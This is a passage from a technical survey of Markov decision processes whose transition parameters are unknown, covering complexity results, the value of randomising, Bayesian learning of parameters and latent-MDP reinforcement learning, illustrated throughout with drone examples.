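Other researchers use decision trees to generalise or compress policies. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) deals with models whose parameters can make them arbitrarily large. It solves small versions, learns a decision tree from their optimal policies and applies the tree to versions that are too large to solve. It aims for a policy that works well in practice, without a guarantee. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) searches for compact tree-shaped policies for a single MDP, which could make each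 entry of a map smaller.

A prepared map also makes a stronger certificate possible. After fixing the map, the engineer draws N fresh values of θ, looks up the policy for each, and checks whether that policy meets the target, instead of asking whether any policy could. Theorem 2 still applies because it requires only a pass or a fail for each sample. The bound then covers the policies that the drone will fly. The samples have to be fresh because a map tuned to particular days will tend to perform better on those days than on new ones.

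## Why is a single policy for all parameter values harder to compute?

The blind problem can start from the same collection of policies as the observing one, with one policy per θ, but it requires the policies for different environments to act alike after any history that could have occurred in all of those environments. This coupling constraint makes the problem harder because an engineer who changes an action to do better in a light wind also changes it in a gale whenever the drone has seen the same things in both.

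Most exact results about this problem concern a finite list of environments. Raskin and Sankur (2014) name this model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* and motivate it with a treatment guideline for two populations of patients. The populations respond differently to treatment, but doctors cannot tell them apart by diagnosis. Treatment may depend on how a patient has responded so far, but the same guideline has to work well for both populations.

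### Two states that no run visits together

Suppose a controller starts in state x or state y with equal probability, takes one action, and the run ends. In both states, action a earns a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and action b does the reverse. The controller can observe its state but not which environment it is in.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
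|---|---|---|---|
| a at x, a at y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a at x, b at y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b at x, a at y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b at x, b at y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Observing: a in environment 1, b in environment 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No blind policy can guarantee a reward above 0.5, because its rewards in the two environments always add up to 1.

The right choice at y depends on the choice at x, because the controller should take a in one of these states and b in the other. Yet no run visits both states, and nothing that happens at x affects y. The choices are connected because the worst case is taken over the environments' totals, and each total averages over both outcomes of the coin. Taking b at y therefore makes up in environment 2 for what the controller loses there by taking a at x.

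### Why working backwards fails

Solving an ordinary MDP requires only one number per state, the best expected reward from there on. Dynamic programming computes these numbers by working backwards from the end. This works because doing better from a later state onwards can never make the overall result worse.

With several environments, "better from y onwards" no longer has a single meaning. Change the example so that x pays 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2 whatever the controller does, and leave y as it was. Taken alone, y calls for a random choice between a and b with equal chances. That earns 0.5 in either environment, while always taking b earns nothing in environment 1. But in the problem as a whole, the random choice at y gives

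- environment 1: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- environment 2: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and always taking b at y gives 0.5 in both. The best policy therefore uses an action that looks as bad as possible when y is considered by itself. If the controller reconsidered its plan on arriving at y, and cared only about the worst case from there on, it would switch to the random choice and halve its guarantee.

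The state-by-state answer of 0.25 would be correct under rectangular uncertainty, where an opponent can pick the environment separately at x and at y. Here the same environment applies to both states.

The computer can still work backwards if it stores more at each state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single expected payoff with a tuple of expected payoffs, one per environment. At y, the deterministic choices give the tuples (1, 0) and (0, 1). The computer can discard a tuple only if another is at least as good in every environment, so it must keep both until it has taken the rest of the problem into account.

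The number of tuples can then grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the controller lands at random in one of k states, each offering the same choice between a and b, but with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every combination of choices gives a different pair of totals, and none is better than another in both environments, because any gain in one environment is an equal loss in the other. The computer must therefore keep all 2^k pairs, which is more than a billion for 30 states.

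### Why the route to a state matters

In an ordinary MDP, the best action depends only on the current state. This isn't true for a policy that can't observe the parameters, even if it only has to do well on average over their possible values.

Give each environment i a weight wᵢ, and score a policy by its weighted average performance. Consider a history h in which the controller passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₜ and takes actions a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. Its probability in environment i is a product of two parts. One part contains the probabilities with which the policy chose those actions. By the coupling constraint, this part is the same in every environment. The other part is the likelihood of the transitions,

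Lᵢ(h) = Pᵢ(s₀, a₀, s₁) × Pᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) × … × Pᵢ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ),

and it differs between environments. Let Qᵢ(h, a) be the expected future reward in environment i if the controller takes action a after h and then continues as well as it can for the weighted average. The common part cancels, so the best action after h is the one that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(h) · Qᵢ(h, a).

Each environment's weight is multiplied by the likelihood of the controller's history in that environment. With only one environment, this multiplies every action's score by the same number and does not affect the choice, so a memoryless policy is enough. With two environments, a history four times as likely in the first as in the second makes the first's weight four times as large relative to the second's.

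A drone example shows how much memory can matter. The drone crosses a field where the wind pushes it sideways with probability 0.2 in environment 1 and 0.8 in environment 2, and it reaches the same gate either way. At the gate, action a succeeds only in environment 1 and action b only in environment 2. The environments have equal weights. If the wind pushed the drone, the updated weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for environment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for environment 2, so the drone should take b. If there was no push, they are 0.4 and 0.1, so it should take a. This policy succeeds with probability 0.8 in both environments. A memoryless policy acts the same way at the gate whether or not the wind pushed the drone, so its average success probability can't exceed 0.5.

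Dividing the updated weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, which makes the calculation Bayes' rule. Dynamic programming works again if the computer treats the state and the weights together as an enlarged state. But the number of enlarged states can be very large, because each history can lead to its own set of weights and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

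An engineer who cares about the worst case has no weights to start from. However, Bordais and Raskin (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that, for a broad class of goals that includes reaching a target, the best worst-case value equals the best average value under the least favourable weights.

This explains what went wrong at y. In the modified example, let w be the weight of environment 1. State x contributes w/2 to the average, and the best action at y contributes the larger of w/2 and (1 − w)/2. The total is 0.5 for any w up to one half and w beyond that, so its minimum is 0.5, as it should be. For any w below one half, b is better than a at y. But for y alone, the least favourable weights are equal, and a and b then tie. Finding suitable weights therefore requires considering the whole problem.

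Even the right weights may not identify the policy. In the original example, the least favourable weights are equal, and every policy then averages 0.5. That includes taking action a in both states, which has a worst case of 0.

### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

In the original example, a coin picks the starting state, so a deterministic policy can hedge by choosing different actions in different states. If the controller always starts in the same state, a deterministic policy can be right in only one environment, and its worst case is 0. Choosing a or b at random with equal probability achieves 0.5 in both environments. Raskin and Sankur give a similar example where only a randomising policy can reach the target with probability 0.5 in each of the two environments.

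Solving each environment separately and then randomising among the solutions can miss the best single policy, as an example by Brice and colleagues shows. The controller has four actions and doesn't know which of two situations it is in. Action b is best in the first and a is best in the second, and choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Choosing between c and d with equal probability guarantees 0.75, but neither is the best action in either situation, so an engineer who kept only the optimal policy for each θ would have discarded both.

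Brice and colleagues prove that, for a task with n environments and a fixed number of steps, the controller never needs to randomise among more than n deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a point whose n coordinates are its expected payoffs in the n environments, and randomising among policies gives a weighted average of their points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such average can be formed from at most n + 1 points. Here n points are enough, because the engineer can instead choose an average that is at least as good in every environment and lies on the boundary of the set of achievable averages. For two environments, a single (possibly biased) coin toss before the run is enough. But the deterministic policies may have to react to the whole history, so each can be very large.

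The controller doesn't need to randomise in two cases. The first is when the engineer maximises average performance over environments with known weights, since a mixture of policies can't have a higher average than the best policy in it. The second is when the goal is to succeed with probability 1 in every environment. If a mixture does that, so does each policy it uses, and the engineer can keep any one of them.

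### Is the hidden environment just a hidden state?

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives observations that may not reveal the true state. An unknown environment looks like a special case of this, and *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an explicit translation. The combined model contains a copy of the MDP for each environment, and its states are pairs (s, i) of an original state and an environment. The controller observes s but not i. A policy that relies only on these observations must act alike in all the copies, so the translation enforces the coupling constraint.

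Researchers nonetheless disagree about whether multiple-environment MDPs are POMDPs. Raskin and Sankur describe them as a special class of POMDPs, and van der Vegt and colleagues call them a proper subclass. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) reply that neither model contains the other.

The answer depends on how the environment's parameters θ are chosen. A POMDP always includes a probability distribution over its initial state. If θ is drawn at random from a known prior, that distribution can include θ, and finding a policy that doesn't observe θ becomes a POMDP problem in which one part of the hidden state never changes. Arming and colleagues use such an encoding to find the policy that performs best on average over a known distribution of parameters.

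If the policy must instead perform well in the worst environment, there is no distribution over environments to put into the POMDP. Chatterjee and colleagues cite the role of randomisation as evidence that the two problems differ. Every POMDP of the kind they consider has deterministic policies that do as well as randomising ones, but the one-state example above has a worst-case value of 0.5 that no deterministic policy can approach. Bordais and Raskin make the same distinction, as do Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*.

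Van der Vegt and colleagues look for a policy that succeeds with probability 1 in every environment. For this problem, the distinction between average and worst case makes no difference, provided every environment has a positive weight, because the average is then 1 exactly when the probability is 1 in each environment. Bordais and Raskin extend this to values close to 1. Suppose that the least likely environment has weight 0.1. A policy with an average of 0.999 must then succeed with probability at least 0.99 in every environment, because a failure probability above 0.01 in any of them would lower the average by more than 0.001. An average further from 1 guarantees much less about the worst case. In the one-state example, the policy that always takes a has an average of 0.5 and a worst case of 0.

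### How much harder the problem becomes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

- P: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- The existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ): the problem reduces to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.
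- PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Unless P equals NP, no problem that is hard for one of the last three classes has a polynomial-time algorithm.

When the controller observes θ, each of the n environments requires a separate calculation, which takes polynomial time. The table compares this case with the blind problem, where one policy must meet the goal in every environment, and with a general POMDP.

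| Goal | θ observed | Blind, several environments | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with probability 1 | P | PSPACE-complete | Complete for exponential time |
| Get as close to probability 1 as desired | P | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Reach a target with at least a given probability | P | NP-hard with only two environments | Undecidable |
| Earn a given expected reward in a fixed number of steps | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
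| The same, when actions may depend only on the time and the current observation | P | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. In the last row, the current observation is the current state, except in a POMDP.

For one known MDP, a graph search can determine whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. A policy that can't observe the parameters must also keep track of which environments are still consistent with what it has seen. There are 2^n − 1 nonempty sets of n environments, so a graph that includes them all is exponentially large in n.

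van der Vegt and colleagues avoid storing this graph. In a multiple-environment MDP, an environment that the controller has ruled out stays ruled out, so the set can shrink at most n − 1 times during a run. Their algorithm explores one shrinking sequence at a time and reuses the memory. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can move, so possibilities that the controller has eliminated may return. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, by translating logical formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists" into questions about environments.

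Chatterjee and colleagues prove that coming arbitrarily close to certainty is also PSPACE-complete. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed in advance, which extends Raskin and Sankur's polynomial-time algorithms for two environments. The difficulty of reaching certainty, or coming arbitrarily close to it, therefore comes from having many environments.

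When the target is a given probability of success, such as 90%, two environments are enough to make the problem hard. Raskin and Sankur prove this using Product-Partition, an NP-hard puzzle that asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal products. They turn it into a control problem as follows.

Suppose a drone is looking for a beacon that emits either radio waves (environment 1) or heat (environment 2). It passes n lookout points and can do one scan at each, either radio or heat. At point i, the wrong kind of scan never finds the beacon, and the right kind finds it with probability 1 − 1/vᵢ, where vᵢ is an integer from the list.

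If the list is 2, 3, 6, a drone that makes a radio scan at the point with 6 and heat scans at the points with 2 and 3 misses a radio beacon with probability 1/6 and a heat beacon with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so it succeeds with probability 5/6 in both environments. No matter how the drone divides its scans between radio and heat, its two failure probabilities multiply to 1/36. At least one of them is therefore 1/6 or more, and both equal 1/6 only if the numbers at the radio points and the numbers at the heat points have the same product. Randomising doesn't help, because the average of the two failure probabilities is at least 1/6 for every deterministic plan, and larger unless the two products are equal.

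For a general list with product V, the drone can succeed with probability 1 − 1/√V in both environments exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that solved the blind problem quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. If the drone knew the type of beacon, it would not need to solve the puzzle. It would use the right scan everywhere and, with the list 2, 3, 6, succeed with probability 35/36.

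In Raskin and Sankur's published construction, the goal is instead to get through all n steps without being stopped. A controller that tosses one coin and then sticks to a single action then meets the threshold whatever the integers are. The construction here rewards detection, so that controller no longer automatically meets the threshold.

The problem in this proof is hard because the drone has to balance two products, and each choice affects both. The difficulty doesn't come from long runs or complicated inference, since the model has no loops and the drone learns nothing useful before it succeeds.

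Chatterjee and colleagues approximate the worst-case value to any desired accuracy, but their method's memory use can grow doubly exponentially. Bordais and Raskin reduce this to exponential memory by approximating the average for a fine grid of weights and taking the lowest result. Polynomial memory is enough if the transition probabilities are written in unary, where the number 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. For general POMDPs, even approximation is undecidable.

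Bovy and colleagues report that maximising the worst-case reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete for multiple-environment MDPs, crediting a 2007 thesis by Yann Le Tallec and the work of Brice and colleagues. Brice and colleagues prove that the problem remains in PSPACE when the controller sees neither the environment nor the full state. An algorithm needs to consider mixtures of only n deterministic policies, and it can explore them piece by piece without writing out a whole policy.

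So a controller that sees the state but not the environment faces a problem as hard, by this measure, as one that sees neither. Bovy and colleagues also look at the opposite extreme, a controller that receives no observations during the run. Planning for it is NP-complete whether there is one possible environment or many. They explain that hiding which of several no-observation models applies gives another no-observation model, whereas hiding which of several MDPs applies gives a model that is no longer an MDP and lacks the property that made MDPs easy.

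### Simpler policies don't make the problem easy

If a policy may look only at the current state and the time, as Steimle and colleagues require, it fits in a short table. Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is still ∃ℝ-complete if the table may assign probabilities to actions.

The reason is that such a policy has to make its random choices independently at each step. Suppose the controller must pass two gates. In environment 1, only action a opens them, and in environment 2, only action b. A controller with memory can toss a coin at the first gate and, if the gate opens, repeat the same action at the second. It succeeds with probability 0.5 in both environments. A controller that looks only at the gate in front of it takes a with some probability p at the first gate and q at the second. It succeeds with probability

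- pq in environment 1
- (1 − p)(1 − q) in environment 2

and the smaller of these is at most 0.25, which it reaches at p = q = 0.5. Bovy and colleagues compare the steps of such a policy to teammates who play against an opponent and can't share a coin. As the number of steps grows, the unknown probabilities multiply into polynomials of higher and higher degree, and the engineer is left with a system of polynomial inequalities to solve.

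In a single POMDP, at least one of the best policies of this kind is always a deterministic table. A computer can check a proposed table quickly, so the problem is in NP. For the same reason, the multiple-environment problem is in NP if the engineer forbids randomising. However, forbidding it can make worst-case performance much worse, since every deterministic table for the two gates has a worst case of 0.

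Memory can also make planning easier. Bovy and colleagues consider a controller that receives no observations and must work across n environments. They find that planning is NP-complete if the controller has at least n memory states, which let it remember which of n action sequences it drew at the start. If the controller is guaranteed only some fixed fraction of that number, such as half, the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete.

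### When the parameters are continuous

For continuous parameters such as wind speed, Junges and colleagues study whether some θ exists for which every policy falls short of a required probability of reaching the target. If no such θ exists, every θ has a good policy, which is what a parameter-observing controller needs. They prove that this question is ∃ℝ-complete when the number of parameters is unlimited, and in NP when it is fixed. It can therefore be hard to prove that every possible environment has a solution, even though observing θ makes it easy to solve the environment at hand.

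A policy that cannot observe the parameters is no easier to certify. Fixing a memoryless policy leaves a Markov chain whose transition probabilities still depend on θ. Deciding whether some θ makes the chain's probability of success at most one half is again ∃ℝ-complete. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists this result even for chains without loops. If the number of parameters is fixed, the chain can be checked in polynomial time, according to the overview in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*.

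In the blind problem, the engineer has to find a policy that meets the target for all θ, as well as check it. Even if the policy must be memoryless, this means asking whether there exist action probabilities that work for all θ. The existential theory of the reals covers only "there exist" questions, and this one also has a "for all" after the "there exist". The results of Junges and colleagues concern the reverse order, in which the policy may depend on θ, so they don't settle how hard the blind version is. The blind version is at least as hard as checking a single policy, because the two problems are the same in a model with no choices.

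## Can a controller learn the parameters while it acts?

A parameter-blind policy with memory can collect evidence about θ as it acts. In the earlier drone example, evidence from a single gust on the way to the gate raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. How much a policy can recover this way depends partly on the kind of evidence the environment supplies.

### A missing card and a duplicated card

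Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate two kinds of evidence with a pair of card games. In one, a standard deck of 52 is missing a card. The player may look at the top card, put it back and shuffle, as often as she likes. The game ends when she names the card she thinks is missing. Her best plan is to keep drawing until she has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average. In some infinite sequences of draws, one of the 51 remaining cards never appears, but these sequences have probability zero, so she wins with probability 1.

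In the other game, the deck contains an extra copy of one card, and the player must name the duplicated card. She can draw many times and name the card she has seen most often. In 1,000 draws, the duplicated card appears about 38 times on average and each of the others about 19 times. By drawing more, she can bring her probability of winning as close to 1 as she likes, but it never reaches 1 because another card may still be ahead by chance.

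Drawing the seven of hearts from a deck with one card missing rules out the environment where that card is the missing one. If a card is duplicated instead, every card can appear in every environment, so no draw rules any of them out. Drawing the seven of hearts only doubles the odds that it, rather than any given other card, is the duplicate.

The same action can produce either proof or probabilistic evidence of which environment the drone is in. Suppose a beacon transmits only in environment 1, and a scan there detects it half the time. One detection proves that the drone is in environment 1. Ten scans with no detection have a probability of only 1/1,024 in environment 1, so they are strong evidence for environment 2, but they don't prove it.

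Chatterjee and colleagues show that whether some policy can succeed with probability 1 in every environment depends only on which transitions are possible in each, not on their probabilities. A controller therefore never needs evidence from frequencies to succeed with probability 1. If failed attempts do no harm, it needs no evidence at all, because it can follow the best policy for environment 1 for a while, then the best one for environment 2, and so on in rotation until one works. For example, someone guessing a four-digit lock code needs no clues if the lock allows unlimited attempts. The card player can't use this strategy because her first guess ends the game.

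### Keeping a list of possible environments

To use evidence that excludes environments, the controller can keep a list J of those that are still possible. J starts out containing all of them. After action a takes the system from s to s′, the controller keeps only the environments where that could have happened:

new J = {i in J : Pᵢ(s, a, s′) > 0}.

Van der Vegt and colleagues give the example of an agent that must name which of three environments it is in. It can ask two questions, and the answer to each is either "switch" or "stay". The answer to question 1 is "switch" only in environment 1, so "stay" leaves environments 2 and 3. Question 2 then distinguishes between those two.

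Van der Vegt and colleagues build the list J into the model by replacing each state s with pairs (s, J). This gives the controller no extra information, because it can always work out J from its history. If the goal is to reach a target with probability 1 in every environment, a policy that depends only on the current pair is enough, although it may have to randomise.

Storing the list of remaining environments can take a lot of memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove this with a family of models that have 2n environments, grouped in pairs. The controller first passes through n steps, each of which rules out one environment from a different pair. It then has n guesses at which environment it is in. A wrong guess rules out only the environment it named, so the controller must try exactly the n environments that remain. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of these, and a controller that uses the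 same memory state for two of them will fail in some environment. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, which is more than a million for 40 environments. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, even for a broader class of goals, a controller never needs more than s·k·2ᵏ memory states for a model with s states and k environments.

The list doesn't reflect how often each outcome occurs, so in the game with the duplicated card, all 52 possibilities stay on it forever. For a goal like a 90% chance of success, the controller also needs to know how likely each environment is. Bordais and Raskin prove that if the environment comes from a known distribution, ignoring an environment whose current probability is b changes the best achievable average by at most b. They also prove that under any policy, after enough actions whose outcomes differ between environments, the probability of at least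 one environment will very probably be close to zero. An algorithm can then drop that environment as if the evidence had excluded it, with a small, known limit on the error.

### How many observations and how much memory

Raskin and Sankur work out the number of observations for two environments. Suppose some outcome has probability d₁ in environment 1 and a higher probability d₂ in environment 2, and write η for the difference. The controller tries the action K times, records how often the outcome occurs, and picks the environment whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a frequency is likely to stray from its true probability, it picks wrongly with probability at most ε if

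K ≥ 2 · ln(1/ε) / η².

If the wind pushes a drone with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, 26 observations are enough to tell them apart with 99% reliability. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the formula gives 922. Halving the difference between the probabilities quadruples the number of observations, while making errors ten times rarer adds only a fixed number.

Raskin and Sankur state in their summary of results that the memory needed is on the order of log(1/ε)/η², the same order as K. But the construction in their proof stores both the number of trials and how many times the outcome occurred, which takes on the order of K² memory states.

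A controller can sometimes learn the parameters with much less memory. If the probability of a push is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, the drone only needs to remember how far one kind of observation is ahead of the other. If it stops when the lead reaches four, it has to distinguish only seven possible leads before then. It picks the wrong environment with probability 1/257, after 6.6 observations on average.

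All this assumes that the controller can repeat the informative action as often as it likes. Raskin and Sankur look for parts of the model where it can. The controller must be able to stay in these states indefinitely in both environments, and some action there must have different transition probabilities in the two.

If chance decides when the sampling ends, the best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose that after each observation there is some probability that a low battery forces the drone to commit to a route. To do as well as possible on average, the drone must pick the more likely environment given everything it has seen, so it needs the exact lead, which can be any size. A counter that stops at 100 reads the same for a lead of 100 as for a lead of 150. If the lead was 150 and the next 120 observations favor the other environment, the counter will point to the wrong one. Raskin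 and Sankur prove that in an example of this type, no policy with finite memory matches the best one. This matters little in practice because such long swings are extremely rare, and Raskin and Sankur also prove that finite memory can come as close to the best performance as desired.

### A wind test for the two-route drone

In the earlier two-route example, route A succeeds with probability 0.9 in a north wind and 0.3 in a south wind, while route B succeeds with probability 0.2 in a north wind and 0.8 in a south wind. Whatever the wind, a blind drone could guarantee a success probability of at most 0.55, and a drone that observes the wind could guarantee 0.80. The blind drone can now test the wind without penalty before choosing a route, and the test is right 80% of the time in either wind.

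If the drone takes A after a "north" reading and B after a "south" reading, it succeeds with probability

- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 in a north wind
- 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 in a south wind.

The drone does worse in the south wind now, so it can raise its worst-case success rate by taking B slightly more often. If it takes A with probability 10/11 after a "north" reading and always takes B after a "south" reading, it succeeds with probability 0.709 in either wind.

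No policy does better. This follows from Bordais and Raskin's result that the best worst case equals the best average under the least favourable weights. Those weights give the north wind a probability of 5/33, or about 15%. Under them, A and B are equally good after a "north" reading, B is better after a "south" reading, and the best average is 0.709.

So one unreliable test closes almost two-thirds of the gap between 0.55 and 0.80. If the drone can run several independent tests, its worst case improves as follows.

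| Free tests | Worst case if it follows the majority | Best possible worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.784 |

With more tests both columns approach 0.80, but they never reach it, because the drone may still be wrong about the wind.

### Learning from a prior

If the engineer knows how often each θ occurs, the goal can be the best average result. The controller's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the environments, updated after each observation. A single observation can make the controller less certain. In a card game that Bordais and Raskin use, the deck is either 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2. Suppose the player begins with a probability of 3/4 that card 2 is the duplicate. Drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7, but drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5, closer to an even chance. Averaged over the possible draws, though, her uncertainty (measured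 by entropy) can't increase.

Arming and colleagues treat θ as part of a POMDP's hidden state and apply existing POMDP solvers. Their smallest example, the learner model, shows how much memory helps. The system passes through state a with probability p or state b with probability 1 − p. The controller then picks action a, which succeeds with probability p, or action b, which succeeds with probability 1 − p. The controller doesn't know p, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

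A policy that always picks the same action succeeds half the time on average. The best policy that can't observe p picks the action that matches the state it passed through. It succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 2/3. A controller that observed p would average 3/4, so remembering that one state gives two-thirds of the improvement that observing p would.

In a second version, the controller can repeat the experiment before choosing. Two experiments are no better than one, because when they disagree the controller knows no more than it did before the first. Three experiments raise the average to 0.70.

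The solver needs a finite list of parameter values, and a coarse list can give misleading results. When Arming and colleagues allowed only p = 0 and p = 1, one experiment revealed p exactly and the computed success probability was 1. With 1,000 evenly spaced values, the computed probability was 0.667.

Arming and colleagues also tried a robot on a 3 × 3 grid and a protocol in which processes must agree on a value. An exact solver was too slow for both, so they used an approximate one that plans for a sample of beliefs. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though the largest POMDPs had only 1,000 and 1,365 states. They also noticed that in many standard test models the best policy is the same for every parameter value, so learning the parameters doesn't help. The agreement protocol was the only exception in one widely used collection.

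In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. One model from this field, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, adds a belief about the unknown probabilities to each state. In a common version, each state and action has its own unknown probabilities, and the belief reduces to a table of counts. If an action has succeeded three times out of four and every success rate was equally likely at the start, the next attempt succeeds with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Because the probabilities are separate, the drone learns nothing about the next cell from a gust in this one. With a parametric model, where the same wind acts on a whole zone, the drone can learn from every cell it crosses.

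### Acting in order to learn

The wind test gives the drone information without affecting anything else. Usually, though, a controller has to use the same actions to steer the system and to learn about it. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, called this problem dual control in 1960.

Suppose the two-route drone has no wind test but makes two deliveries on the same day, in the same wind. North and south winds are equally likely, and if a delivery fails, the parcel is lost but the drone is not. A third route, a sheltered detour, succeeds with probability 0.65 in either wind. In the table, the drone chooses the best second route given what happened on the first trip.

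| First trip | Success on first trip | Success on second trip | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Route A | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Route B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.23 |

The drone is most likely to deliver on the first trip if it takes the detour, but the outcome gives no information about the wind. On route A, a success suggests a north wind and a failure suggests a south wind. Taking route A first loses an average of 0.05 deliveries on the first trip and gains 0.09 on the second.

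A controller that always picked the best route for the next trip would take the detour every day and never learn anything. A Bayes-adaptive MDP avoids this because the value of each action includes the value of the belief it leads to. Solving one exactly is rarely possible.

### Learning the environments themselves

So far the engineer has known the transition probabilities of every environment, and the controller only had to find out which one it was in. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that these probabilities are known in *RL for Latent MDPs*. In a latent MDP, one of M environments is picked at random at the start of each episode, or run, and the learner isn't told which. The learner also doesn't know how any of the environments behaves, so it has to find a good policy from experience over many episodes.

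Learning can provably take on the order of (SA/M)^M episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of environments. If SA is 100, that is 2,500 episodes for two environments but 3.2 million for five, leaving out constant factors and the accuracy required. The proof uses something like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one environment, while wrong sequences earn nothing and give no clue about the right one.

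The problem becomes much easier if the learner is told at the end of each episode which environment it was in. The controller still acts blind, but the learner can sort its data by environment, so the number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves on this by showing that the learner's total shortfall from the best blind policy need grow only logarithmically with episode length. An operator who can't measure the wind in flight may therefore still gain a lot by checking weather records afterwards.

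Kwon and colleagues tested their algorithm in experiments with seven environments, 15 states and episodes of 30 steps. It found the best policy when it was told after each episode which environment it had been in. When it had to infer the environment, it did equally well if its initial estimate of the model was good, but settled on a worse policy if the estimate was poor.

Inference works best when the environments differ clearly. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, assume that, for every state and action, the transition probabilities of any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). They show that learning with a polynomial number of episodes requires episodes of at least about

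log(M/ε)/δ²

steps, where ε is the allowed shortfall, and that slightly longer ones are enough. An episode of about this length lets the controller identify its environment with an error probability of at most ε. The dependence on δ² matches the dependence on η² in Raskin and Sankur's formula.

When environments don't differ clearly, earlier algorithms could need a number of episodes exponential in episode length. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm that avoids this without extra assumptions. The number of episodes is still exponential in M, as the combination lock requires, but polynomial in the other quantities when M is fixed. This is consistent with the lower bound from Chen and colleagues, which applies to methods that must also stay polynomial in M.

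### When learning fails

Memory can't help with a decision that comes before any evidence. In the valley where the drone must choose the left or right side before it feels any wind, every blind policy has the same empty history at that point. Even when evidence is available, the mistakes that produce it may do too much damage. Suppose that in the two-delivery example, a failed trip destroys the drone. Starting with route A now gives 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 1.05 expected deliveries, while taking the detour twice gives 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 1.07. The drone should therefore take the detour both times, even though it learns nothing about the wind that way.

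A short run has a similar effect. If the drone has only one delivery to make, it has no later trip on which to use what it learns, so it should take the detour. And if it takes hundreds of observations to tell two winds apart, a drone that crosses the valley in 50 steps will land before it has collected enough.

Probing can also do more harm than good. In the two-route example without the detour, and with equally likely winds, one wind test raises the average chance of success from 0.60 to 0.73. If the fuel it uses lowers that chance by more than 0.13, the drone shouldn't test. After a "north" reading, one more test has no value even if it uses no fuel, because the drone would take A whatever the result. A conflicting reading would only cancel out the first, and A would still be the better route.

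Finally, θ may change faster than the controller can estimate it. Suppose the wind switches between north and south with probability 0.3 before each test. However many "north" readings the controller gets in a row, there is still about a 12% chance that the wind is now in the south. If the probability of a switch is 0.1, that chance falls to about 4%. Adaptive controllers, including learned ones in robots, can give recent observations more weight, but they then have fewer observations to rely on. If it takes 900 observations to tell two conditions apart, θ has to stay constant for roughly that long.

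## What changes if each state's uncertainty is treated as independent?

When θ changes faster than a controller can estimate it, observing one cell of the valley is little help in predicting the next. An engineer can go further and treat the wind in each cell as independent of the wind in every other cell. This assumption makes a policy that can't observe θ almost as easy to compute as a policy for a known MDP, but it is often false because one storm can cover the whole valley.

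### Two kinds of independence

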